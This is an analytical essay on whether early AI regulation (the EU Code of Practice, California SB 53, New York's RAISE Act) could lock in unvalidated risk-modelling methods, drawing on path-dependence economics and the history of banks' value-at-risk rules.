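# Premature lock-in of AI risk modelling methods through early regulation

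## The worry and the rules behind it

AI risk modelling means tracing how an advanced AI system could contribute to serious harm and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess these risks, although researchers had not yet agreed on which methods work. The worry about premature lock-in is that developers will keep using the methods from their first rounds of compliance even after someone has found a better one, because switching has become expensive.

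An invented case shows how that could happen. A company wants to release a new model in Europe. It must assess the risk that criminals will use the model for large-scale cyberattacks and report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. No official list of methods exists, so its staff choose one. They divide a ransomware attack into four steps (finding a target, getting in, spreading through the network, encrypting the files), run the model on a public set of hacking exercises, ask ten experts how much a model with that result would help at each step, and combine the answers into a single rating of "moderate". The AI Office raises no objection. Some months later, a second company must file the same kind of report. Its engineers could design a different method, but its lawyers have read the published summary of the first company's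 report and know that the AI Office did not object to this one, so they copy it. By the time a fifth company files, auditors have checklists for the four steps and consultants sell the steps as a package. No one has checked whether models rated "moderate" lead to less damage than models rated "critical".

### Terms

Five terms recur in the rules and in the debate about them. The examples come from the ransomware case.

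| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, joined to an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is | The chain from choosing a target to encrypting its files, with a probability for each step and a loss in euros at the end |
| Scenario template | A standard set of causal steps from hazard to harm that assessors reuse for one AI model after another | The same four steps, applied to every new release |
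| Capability threshold | A level of measured or judged AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop | "The model can break into a well-defended company network without human help" |
| Risk tier | A defined level of systemic risk, usually in terms of capabilities, against which a provider decides whether risk is acceptable | Tier 1: the model speeds up professionals. Tier 2: it lets a novice do a professional's work |
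| Risk score | A number or label that sums up a risk | "Moderate", or the cell "unlikely, high impact" in a matrix |

Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's or group's chance of causing harm. Validity is how well a method measures or predicts the harm it is used to assess.

A capability threshold is easily mistaken for a measure of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A model may write excellent malware but cause little damage because defenders patch quickly, while a weaker model may cause more because thousands of novices can afford it. Developers nevertheless organise their safety frameworks, the published documents on how they assess and manage severe risks, around capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum,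 an industry body, says in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and then test for them. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most risk management standards for AI date from before general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. The April version of the paper adds that established standards typically base the acceptance of risk on explicit methods for finding a tolerable level, whereas frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. This makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they aren't tied directly to a concrete accident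 or harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) therefore recommended quantitative estimates wherever modelling is possible, and systematic scenarios where the error bars would be unacceptably large.

### What the Code asks for

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") applies to providers of models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. With so few companies, even one accepted report is a large share of all precedent.

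The process starts with scenarios. Providers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail". The Code doesn't provide a scenario template or prescribe a technique for writing scenarios.

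The next step is analysis. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" tests of the model and gives a long list of examples, including benchmarks, adversarial testing and human uplift studies. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, requires only that providers "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on their scenarios and take into account the information they have gathered. It gives no example methods. The glossary defines risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", so the Code's term covers only the causal half of a risk model as defined above.

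Measure 3.4 covers the other half, the numbers. Providers must "estimate the probability and severity of harm", again with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The text is specific about the format of the estimate but not about how to reach it. An estimate may be quantitative or qualitative, and may take the form of a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". The three examples given are a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix of words, such as "probability: unlikely" against "impact: high"; and a matrix with ranges for percentages and for damage in euros. None of them is a probability distribution, and a compliance officer reading quickly could reasonably conclude that a one-word score is enough.

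Measure 4.1, the next and most prescriptive step in the sequence, sets out how providers decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must set risk tiers that "are defined in terms of model capabilities", that "are measurable", and that include at least one tier the model has not reached. They may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics to a tier. They may use a criterion other than tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is also not one of the four that every provider must consider. Under this wording, a company could not set its criterion for cyber offence purely in expected annual losses; it could only add the losses to a capability tier. The provider must also explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only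 if it finds the risks acceptable.

So the Code leaves the choice of risk modelling method open but largely settles the type of criterion for judging risk. Its insistence on measurable tiers has a known drawback. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect proxies because they focus on what people can measure, even when the underlying risk cannot be fully measured. The report is discussing thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, but the same problem applies to tiers.

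One provision also lets providers rely on old assessments. If a new model scores no higher than an earlier one on relevant benchmarks, raises no materially different scenario and shows no other sign of added risk, the provider may treat it as "similarly safe or safer" and skip some of the work, such as commissioning outside evaluators. This spares companies pointless repetition, but it also lets them rely on a weak first assessment for later models, at least until someone finds reasonable grounds to doubt that assessment.

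### What "state of the art" means

The glossary defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. It defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The second company in the ransomware case copied a method because the first had passed using it. On a plain reading, that makes the method best practice at most, and Measure 3.3 requires more. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote a policy memo on the question, also reads the text as requiring validation from the wider community of experts, not just acceptance among providers.

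In their memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) observe that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when to update expectations in light of new evidence. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in risk modelling is, and they compare two leading proposals that divide the problem quite differently.

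The first candidate is scenario-based estimation. The modeller picks representative attacks, breaks each into steps, and sets a baseline from historical data. Human experts, or language models acting as experts, then estimate how a given benchmark result changes the probability of success at each step. A simulation combines their answers into a range for expected annual damage. The rival proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that feed into it. It includes defences as well as attacks, and it produces the probability that a threat crosses a threshold set in advance, such as one that would trigger a pause in deployment. A provider could defend either method today as the forefront of research, and could probably defend a cruder one too.

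### The Code's legal weight

The Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the AI Act. Article 55(2) of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 55*, lets them rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. The Code gives less protection. Its objectives, set out in full in Zacherl's (2025) unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

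The Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that follow neither a code nor a standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. No risk modelling method is therefore compulsory, for signatories or for anyone else. Any pressure to converge on one would have to come from practice. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and a company that repeats a familiar method knows roughly what questions to expect, while a company with a new one has to persuade the regulator from scratch. A harmonised standard that named a particular method would entrench it more than anything in the Code does.

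### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk", and to publish risk assessments and mitigation protocols tied to those thresholds. A risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law sets this level of harm but largely lets developers decide how to assess the risk.

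New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to establish and disclose safety frameworks that address severe harms, such as automated crime or AI-assisted development of biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. Jackson and colleagues see it and the California statute as part of a wider movement towards enforceable limits based on measurable risk rather than purely qualitative descriptions of capability. Their discussion of American rules omits a third state measure, Illinois' SB 315.

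### The claim, stated precisely

Methodological lock-in is the continued use of a method because switching is costly, when a better method is available. Applied to AI risk modelling under early regulation, the claim has four conditions:

1. Providers adopt a method in order to comply.
2. Nobody has established that the method is valid.
3. Switching to another method becomes costly for providers, auditors or regulators.
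4. A better method becomes available, and they pass it over.

All four conditions have to hold. If the method turns out to be valid, its spread is good. If switching stays easy, the field can correct a bad start. And if nothing better exists, the field is stuck because it lacks knowledge, a different problem that calls for research rather than easier revision.

Lack of validity is the best supported of the four at present. Engineers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues therefore conclude that the standard way of validating a risk model is missing. But this makes it just as hard to show that a rival method predicts harm better than the incumbent, so a regulator who stays with the incumbent has not obviously made a mistake. Lack of validity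 is thus a reason to switch only if methods can be ranked without full validation. Jackson and colleagues suggest a few ways to do this, including testing whether a model's output changes greatly when a doubtful input changes a little, and comparing one step of the model with a controlled trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI help. Such evidence could support a judgement that one method is better than another at a particular job, but seldom a broader one.

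Ordinary standardisation satisfies the first condition and often the third, and it has clear benefits. When several groups model the same attack with different structures, their results are hard to compare. Shared building blocks also reduce duplicated effort. Cybersecurity already has one in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but no equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control. Building even an imperfect risk model requires its developers to write down their assumptions, which has some value even before the model produces an estimate. The case against early convergence is that the field may need several models side by side, as workshop participants increasingly expected. Different policy questions call for different designs, and disagreement between models provides information that a single template would remove.

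Lock-in also differs from a rule going out of date. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the European think tank interface, describes the regulator's usual dilemma between rules so specific that they become obsolete before anyone implements them and rules so vague that companies are unsure what compliance looks like. If a law names a test that every new model passes, everybody can see the fault, and an amendment fixes it. "State of the art" can hardly become obsolete in that way, but practice under it can still freeze if each provider cites the previous one's report. The text would still look current, so there would be nothing in it to amend.

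Several authors come close to voicing this worry, but none states all of it in the passages at hand. Jackson and colleagues write that choices about a risk model's architecture are "difficult to revisit once decided on", but they mean the modeller's own design work, not a regulator's habits. They also warn that without agreed standards of validation the field may produce "risk models of dubious value". Ziosi and colleagues fear that current initiatives, including the EU's, "risk relying on flawed assumptions about the state of the field". They expect duplicated work and confusion as a result, which is closer to the opposite of premature uniformity. Eder and colleagues point out that a procedure for deciding when expectations should change is missing. The four-part claim combines concerns that these authors raise separately. Anyone who holds it could accept Jackson and colleagues' view that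 the most important near-term priority is to set up governance arrangements under which people can develop, validate and review risk models repeatedly, without first settling every open question.

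## Why an early method can outlast a better one in theory

The claim's fourth condition assumes that companies pass over a better method even when they could switch to it, which they seem to have no reason to do. Economists have studied this puzzle since the 1980s. They call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, sometimes trivial ones, as well as on the merits of the options. The founding papers, by Paul David and W. Brian Arthur, are about typewriters and competing technologies, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to compliance.

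### Keyboards and typists

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains why computer keyboards keep the layout of a typewriter from 1873. That machine's typebars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession, so its inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. The layout was not yet well established at the start of the 1880s. The United States can't have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors were bringing out typewriters that avoided jamming entirely. Some of these came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

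David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and suited the QWERTY keyboard from the start. After that, offices gained most from buying the machine that available typists could use, and learners gained most from learning the layout that offices owned. Each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely. Changing a keyboard cost less than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David calls the three causes technical interrelatedness (machine and skill must match), economies of scale (each user lowers the cost for others) and quasi-irreversible investment (typists can't recover the time they spent on training).

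Auditors and officials learn to read compliance reports in a particular form, much as typists learn a keyboard layout. A company can rework its own report but can't retrain its readers, so it writes what they already know how to read. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument to organisations. Shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction, and the codes an organisation uses to pass information resemble long-lived equipment. A rating of "moderate" is one such code, and it is useful only among people who have learned to read it the same way.

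Historians and economists dispute whether QWERTY was ever the wrong choice. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that QWERTY was about as close to optimal as its designers could have managed in 1873, for a problem that was serious but temporary. On that reading, QWERTY was a sound choice that stayed in use after the problem it addressed had gone. A risk model that suits today's AI systems could likewise stay in use after it no longer fits.

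### Arthur's model

The mathematics comes from Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, users arrive one at a time, and each must choose one of two technologies and keep it. The benefit a user gets from a technology has a fixed part, which depends on the user's own needs, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already chosen it. Users can't wait, because their old machines have worn out. Neither technology has an owner who could cut its price to win customers.

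These assumptions fit compliance rather well. A company with a report due can't wait for a better method, and it can usually copy a published one for free. Suppose method A is worth 10 to a company and method B is worth 14, and each company already using a method adds 1 to its worth for the next one. The first five companies file when only A is ready, and then B appears. The sixth company gets 10 + 5 = 15 from A and 14 from B, so it chooses A, although B would be worth 14 + 5 = 19 to it if the first five had switched. The seventh company compares 16 with 14, and the gap grows by 1 with each company after that. If B had appeared after three reports, the fourth company would have compared 13 with 14 and chosen B.

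Intervening also becomes more expensive as reports on A accumulate. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the sixth company to try B, but after ten reports on A the subsidy would have to exceed 6. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) finds that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge a locked-in technology. He adds that users' expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the lock-in.

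Arthur's full model has two kinds of user, in equal numbers and with opposite preferences, who arrive in random order. One technology can therefore take over even if neither arrives first. Its lead over the other rises and falls at random, but if the lead grows large enough, even users who prefer the other technology choose the leader, and so does every later user. In the example, a company that values B more would choose A once A was five users ahead. If half the companies had the reverse preference, it would take 25 choices on average for one method to gain a lead of five.

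The Code's drafters expected it to cover fewer companies than that. Chance alone might therefore not lock in a method in the first round of reports, though companies would make further choices as they filed reports for new models. Lock-in seems more likely to happen because a method is ready first or because the AI Office accepts it first. Arthur thought that most real cases were like this. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and by the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it.

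The example is also limited, because later companies really are better off choosing A if the first five stay with it. B starts with no users and never catches up. B is the better choice overall only if the existing users also switch, or if it improves faster than A. Suppose each user adds 2 to the value of B but still only 1 to that of A. Five new companies would then get 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 if they all chose B, a total of 90, against 85 if they all chose A. The first would still lose 1 by choosing B, so it has no reason of its own to do so.

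### What grows with use in compliance

When companies file risk assessments, several things could create increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. The entries below are deduced from David's three ingredients and are not measured costs.

| Source | Why it grows with use | What a company pays to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | Each report that passes without objection shows the next company what to expect | New legal advice, and the risk that officials reject the report |
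| Auditors' training | Auditors check a familiar method faster and know its usual mistakes | Longer audits while auditors learn |
| Comparability with past reports | Readers can compare a new rating with a longer series of old ones | Reassessing older models, or a break in the series |
| Software | Companies and vendors build tools that run the tests and fill in the report | Rebuilding the tools and checking that they work |
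| Staff | More people know the method, so hiring gets easier | Retraining, and mistakes in the first reports |

David noticed a further problem with staff training in the typewriter business. Employers had little reason to teach typists a new layout, because the typists could take the skill to another firm. The wartime Navy, not a private employer, ran the retraining experiment. An AI company that trains its analysts in an unfamiliar method would likewise be paying for a skill they could take to a rival.

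In Arthur's model, a technology can improve as people use it, as aircraft do when engineers gain experience of flying them. Of the benefits listed, auditors' skill and comparability can improve risk assessment in a similar way. Legal certainty helps only the company, because a method doesn't get better at predicting cyberattacks when five companies have used it without trouble. If legal certainty made up the entire bonus in the example, the sixth company would still choose A, 15 against 14, but the public would get a method worth 10 instead of one worth 14. Compliance could therefore produce a worse outcome than Arthur's model does, because the company's gain from following others wouldn't benefit the public.

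### When persistence is an error

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) objected that this literature fails to distinguish three situations, which they call degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people later regret the choice but couldn't have known better when they made it. In the third, people failed to take a better, feasible path that they knew about or could have known about. Only the third is an error that someone could have avoided or could still correct. To show that such an error exists, a critic has to name a remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including administrative costs.

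Liebowitz and Margolis argue that avoidable errors of this kind should be rare in markets because people can profit from knowing about a better option. In a table they take from Arthur, one technology is worth 10 to its first user and the other only 4, but the second improves faster. If everybody knows these payoffs and expects enough users, they can all choose the second technology from the start, and if nobody knows them, choosing the first is not an avoidable mistake. An avoidable mistake happens only when somebody knows the payoffs but cannot profit from that knowledge. The owner of the better technology usually can, by subsidising early users and recovering the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 users, this owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on subsidies, compared with 1,450 for the owner of the worse technology.

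Their real-world example is the home video recorder, where the product buyers preferred overtook one with a head start. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax, mainly because the tapes ran longer. Economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory tests in 2009 to see whether market participants would stay with an inferior product over time, and found no cases of it, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

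Risk assessment lacks some of the conditions behind these results. It was easy to see whether a tape was long enough for a film, but nobody can observe directly whether a risk model predicts catastrophes. A researcher who publishes a better method for anyone to copy also can't charge later users for it, and so can't use that income to subsidize early ones. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) limit their claim to private markets, where they find no empirical support for harmful lock-in, and write that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". They add that precedent makes path dependence in law look almost self-evident, so a special argument is needed to show its absence. Anyone alleging a regulatory error must still meet their demand for proof, but their objection gives little reason to assume that regulation corrects itself as markets may.

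Applied to AI, the three degrees place the possible error later than the original choice. A company that adopts a scenario template in 2026, when no one can show that another works better, may be making a reasonable choice. If evidence for a better method arrives in 2029 and switching would be worthwhile, keeping the template becomes an error at that point. Critics who blame the original choice would need to show that someone could have known better at the time. They should also be careful with claims about what a neglected method would have become with equal investment. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nobody can refute such claims or supply a real example of one, since both would require knowledge that nobody gained.

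Not knowing which method is better doesn't always excuse choosing the worse one, however. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody knows the merits of two technologies, and each trial improves a technology and reveals more about it. Individual users have little reason to run trials for the benefit of others, but a central planner does. A regulator who could easily have compared two risk models, and chose not to, would find it harder to plead ignorance.

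The six companies in the worked example illustrate a correctable error. If each company's payoff depends on how many others use the same method now, all six get 15 on A and would get 19 on B, but a company that moved alone would drop to 14. So no company moves, although all six would gain from a joint move that cost each of them less than 4. A regulator could solve this by setting a common date for the change, which should be far easier with a dozen companies than with every typist in America. If moving cost each company 6, staying with A would be the right decision, though it would still count as methodological lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis report that the legal scholar Mark Roe calls such cases semi-strong path dependence, meaning that the path isn't the best one but isn't worth fixing.

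### Adopting now or waiting

Whether regulators should standardise early or wait for a good method depends on what people lose during the wait and how hard it is to change methods later. Concern about lock-in may favour waiting, but Cabral and Kretschmer write in their study of standards battles that, in high-definition television and mobile telephony, the European Commission was mainly concerned with standardising early.

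Over a hypothetical ten-year period, method A is available from the start and yields a benefit of 3 a year. Method B, which yields 8 a year, has a 40 percent chance of arriving after year three. A regulator can require A at once and switch if B arrives, or wait three years and then require whichever method is best.

Waiting yields nothing for three years, then 7 × 8 = 56 if B has arrived and 7 × 3 = 21 if it hasn't. The expected total is 0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 21 = 35. Adopting A at once adds 3 × 3 = 9 over the first three years, but carries a 40 percent chance of incurring the switching cost. Adopting A at once is therefore better if the switching cost is below 9 / 0.4 = 22.5.

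| Cost of switching | Expected total if A starts now | Expected total after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 35 |
| 22.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 30 | 32 | 35 |
| 40 | 30 (nobody switches) | 35 |

In the last row, switching costs 40 but gains only 7 × 5 = 35, so everyone stays with A even if B arrives. At that point, Liebowitz and Margolis would see nothing worth correcting. The regulator made the correctable mistake earlier, when it knew that a better method might arrive but did nothing to keep the cost of switching low.

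In this example, lowering the switching cost is better than waiting. Waiting raises the expected total from 30 to 35, while cutting the switching cost from 40 to 5 raises it to 42. The regulator could therefore spend up to 7 on the cut before waiting became as attractive. It might spend the money on legal devices, such as fixed review dates, or on asking companies to keep raw test results so that someone can reanalyse them with a new method.

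The conclusion depends on how likely B is to arrive. If the chance is less than about 26 percent, adopting A is better at any switching cost, because even someone stuck with A for the full ten years gets more on average than someone who waits. Adopting A early might also make B less likely, if researchers stop looking for alternatives once a method is official. But in the example, with a switching cost of 5, adoption remains better unless it cuts the chance of B from 40 percent to below about 17 percent.

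The value of the first method matters more. If A yields only 1 a year, the limit on the switching cost falls from 22.5 to 7.5. If A does net harm, because a reassuring score leads people to release dangerous models, waiting is better even when the switching cost is zero. The case for early adoption therefore depends on whether an unvalidated method is at least mildly useful. It has some use because companies must spell out their assumptions to apply it, though the fifth company to copy a template gains less from this than the first company to design one.

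Legislators could also require companies to assess risk without prescribing how. Suppose companies would use A anyway, and making it a binding standard adds only 1 a year by making comparison easier. Waiting three years to set the standard then gives up 3, and standardising at once is better only if the standard adds less than 7.5 to the cost of switching later. It can therefore make sense to require some form of assessment years before requiring a particular method.

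### What the models leave out

Both examples assume that the value of each method is known. Real companies, auditors and officials would disagree about whether B is worth 14 or 8. The sixth company may stay with A because it doubts that B is better. Making the switch cheaper wouldn't change its mind, though a comparative trial might.

The ten-year example also adds up costs and benefits without showing who bears or receives them. The company pays for new software and legal advice, while most of the gain from better risk assessment goes to people who might otherwise be harmed. If switching costs the company 10 and benefits society by 35, but only 5 of that reaches the company, it will keep its current method. Competition can make a company more reluctant to switch. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, model a firm that suffers a temporary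 disadvantage when it adopts a new technology, and a rival may take the buyers the firm needs in order to learn. Such a firm may reject a technology that would leave everyone better off, or prefer one that pays off sooner but is worth less overall. An AI developer whose release slips while its staff learn a new risk model could face the same choice. However, Pérez and Ponce also find that more competition leads the firm to adopt more technologies.

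Institutions are also missing, or appear only as a fixed cost. In *Understanding Carbon lock-in*, Unruh argues that large technological systems and the public and private institutions around them develop together and reinforce each other. An AI audit firm that earns its income from one template might lobby to keep it, and officials who have publicly defended the template might be reluctant to drop it. Switching costs would then rise over time, even if no new company adopted the method. In the ten-year example, a cost that started at zero and grew by 8 a year would reach 24 by the end of year three, just above the point at which waiting becomes better.

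A single winner is also less likely if the gains from use level off. Arthur notes that two technologies can then share a market. In the six-company example, suppose the first three users of A each add 1 to its worth and later users add nothing. A's worth then stops rising at 13, and the sixth company chooses B, which is worth 14. Legal certainty could plausibly work like this, because lawyers may learn little from a fourth accepted report that they hadn't learned from the first three. If so, a better method could still gain users after many companies had adopted the old one, provided the difference in merit was large enough for companies to see.

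## What happened when other industries fixed risk methods early

In the mid-1990s, bank supervisors adopted an imperfect risk measure rather than wait for a better one. US cybersecurity officials later did much the same with a severity score for software flaws. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, distrusted a new method of estimating accident risk and took two decades to commit to using it widely.

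### Banking: value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a bank's ten-day VaR at the 99 percent level is €10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose. The two invented portfolios below have the same VaR, but one could ruin a small bank.

| Ten-day outcome | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
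|---|---|---|
| Best 97.5% of periods | No loss | No loss |
| Next 1.5% | €10 million loss | €10 million loss |
| Worst 1% | €12 million loss | €200 million loss |
| VaR at 99% | €10 million | €10 million |
| Expected shortfall at 97.5% | €10.8 million | €86 million |

Expected shortfall, in the last row, is the average loss in the worst cases, here 2.5 percent of them. For portfolio B it is (1.5 × 10 + 1 × 200) / 2.5 = €86 million. A trader who swapped A for B in return for a fee would leave the bank's VaR unchanged but make its expected shortfall eight times as high.

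Large banks began measuring their trading risk with value at risk (VaR) in the early 1990s, according to *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014). The Basel Committee, a forum of banking supervisors from the major economies, at first proposed a standard calculation for every bank, in April 1993. The banks asked to use their own models instead, and two years later the Committee agreed. It described the final rules in the *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) and gave supervisors until the end of 1997 to apply them. American agencies published their version in September 1996, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996).

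A bank using its own model had to calculate VaR every day at the 99 percent level, for a ten-day price shock, from at least one year of market history. It then had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR over the last sixty business days, whichever was higher. If VaR stayed at €10 million, the bank would have to hold €30 million against each portfolio in the table. That is ample for A, but B's worst outcome is more than six times that amount.

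The supervisors knew the measure was weak. When banks complained that multiplying by three was excessive, the Basel Committee listed its reasons. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning extreme moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply. Volatility can change abruptly, so the past may be a poor guide, and models can't adequately capture exceptional events. The Committee also reserved the right to change the specifications as it gained experience, and banks whose forecasts did badly against actual results faced a higher multiplier. Few rules start with so many provisions for correction, but banks also had to use the regulatory forecast in their own management decisions, which spread the official parameters beyond the compliance department.

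The faults became obvious in 2007 and 2008. The consultancy McKinsey reported that many banks had more than 30 days on which losses exceeded VaR, when 3 to 5 would have been normal. In *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009), the Basel Committee wrote that most banks' trading losses had been significantly higher than the minimum capital under the old rules. It said a main contributing factor was that the 1996 framework did not capture some key risks.

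O'Brien and Szerszen, economists at the US Federal Reserve, used confidential daily data from five large American banks, from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates were too high, roughly twice what their trading results justified, and losses almost never exceeded them. After that date losses exceeded VaR far too often, and on days close together. The banks based their estimates on one to five years of market history, so quiet years kept the estimates low after conditions had changed. At two of the five banks, VaR rose very slowly even as large losses continued.

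Over the whole period, the rate of excess losses, or breaches, at four of the five banks was statistically indistinguishable from the intended 1 percent. A hypothetical model with no breaches in 1,500 calm days and 20 in the next 500 would also have an overall rate of exactly 1 percent, even though it failed four times as often as it should have in the bad years. A supervisor who only counted breaches would have passed it. Before the crisis, the same supervisor would have seen almost no breaches and had no reason to raise the multiplier.

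O'Brien and Szerszen recount an earlier study, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), that found the same problem at six large American banks between 1998 and 2000. The banks' VaRs were too high on average, but breaches clustered after Russia's default in August 1998. A simple model that raises its forecast after large recent swings in a bank's results was at least as accurate as the banks' own elaborate systems. In O'Brien and Szerszen's later study, a model of this type did better than the banks' systems, and its breaches did not cluster.

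This looks like the fourth condition for lock-in, a better method that people pass over, but the simple model had a serious drawback because it used only the bank's total profit and loss and so couldn't show which positions were creating the risk. It also overreacted to large one-day shocks, and the better-performing banks' own VaRs predicted the next day's volatility better. A supervisor in 2002 could reasonably have asked banks to run the simple model as a check, but replacing VaR with it would have been harder to defend.

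#### Thirty years of correction

Supervisors had begun to fix some of these problems before the crisis. In July 2005 they agreed to require extra capital against defaults, because banks were trading more credit products whose risk VaR did not reflect. In March 2008 they decided to go further. The revised rules of July 2009 required banks to hold capital against stressed VaR in addition to ordinary VaR. Stressed VaR applies the same formula to a year of significant losses instead of the most recent year. The Basel Committee estimated that the full package would increase average capital requirements for trading activities by two to three times their existing level, excluding one specialised class of credit trades. Banks were to comply by the end of 2010, but the rules took effect a year later.

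Stressed VaR addressed the models' reliance on recent data but still ignored the size of losses in the tail. If portfolio B's €200 million loss lies beyond the 99th percentile in a bad year too, stressed VaR also misses it. In May 2012 the Committee therefore proposed, in its first *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), to replace VaR with expected shortfall. The supervisors came close to admitting path dependence when they attributed the use of VaR largely to historical precedent and industry practice, as paraphrased in Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), an article by the law firm Clayton Utz.

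The second consultation, also called *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), criticised the 1996 measure more bluntly. The measure had given banks an incentive to take on tail risk, as in the swap of A for B. It had also assumed that banks could sell or hedge any position within ten days, and in the crisis they often couldn't. The Committee settled on expected shortfall at 97.5 percent because this gives broadly the same figure as VaR at 99 percent in ordinary cases. If losses follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33, but the two diverge when the tail is fat.

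The Basel Committee also described a problem that the theory of competing technologies doesn't cover. Supervisors could withdraw a bank's permission to use its own model, but the bank would then have to use the standard calculation. The two methods could give such different capital requirements that withdrawal was not a credible option, even for a model that performed badly. The remedy was to make every bank calculate the standard figure all the time, so that supervisors would always have a working alternative.

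European banks are still waiting to switch to new market-risk rules more than fourteen years after they were first proposed. The European Union has postponed the rules several times, most recently to 1 January 2027. The European Commission (2025) cited slow progress in other major jurisdictions and the competitiveness of EU banks as reasons for the latest delay. In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory arm delayed the part of the reform that covers banks' own models until January 2028, also because of uncertainty abroad (IFR, 2025).

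The Commission then adopted a further act in June 2026. For three years, a multiplier would reduce the new capital requirements to the level of the old ones for banks that would otherwise face higher ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, extendable by another three, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). If the act stands, affected banks will calculate their risk by the new method from 2027 but hold about as much capital as before until 2030.

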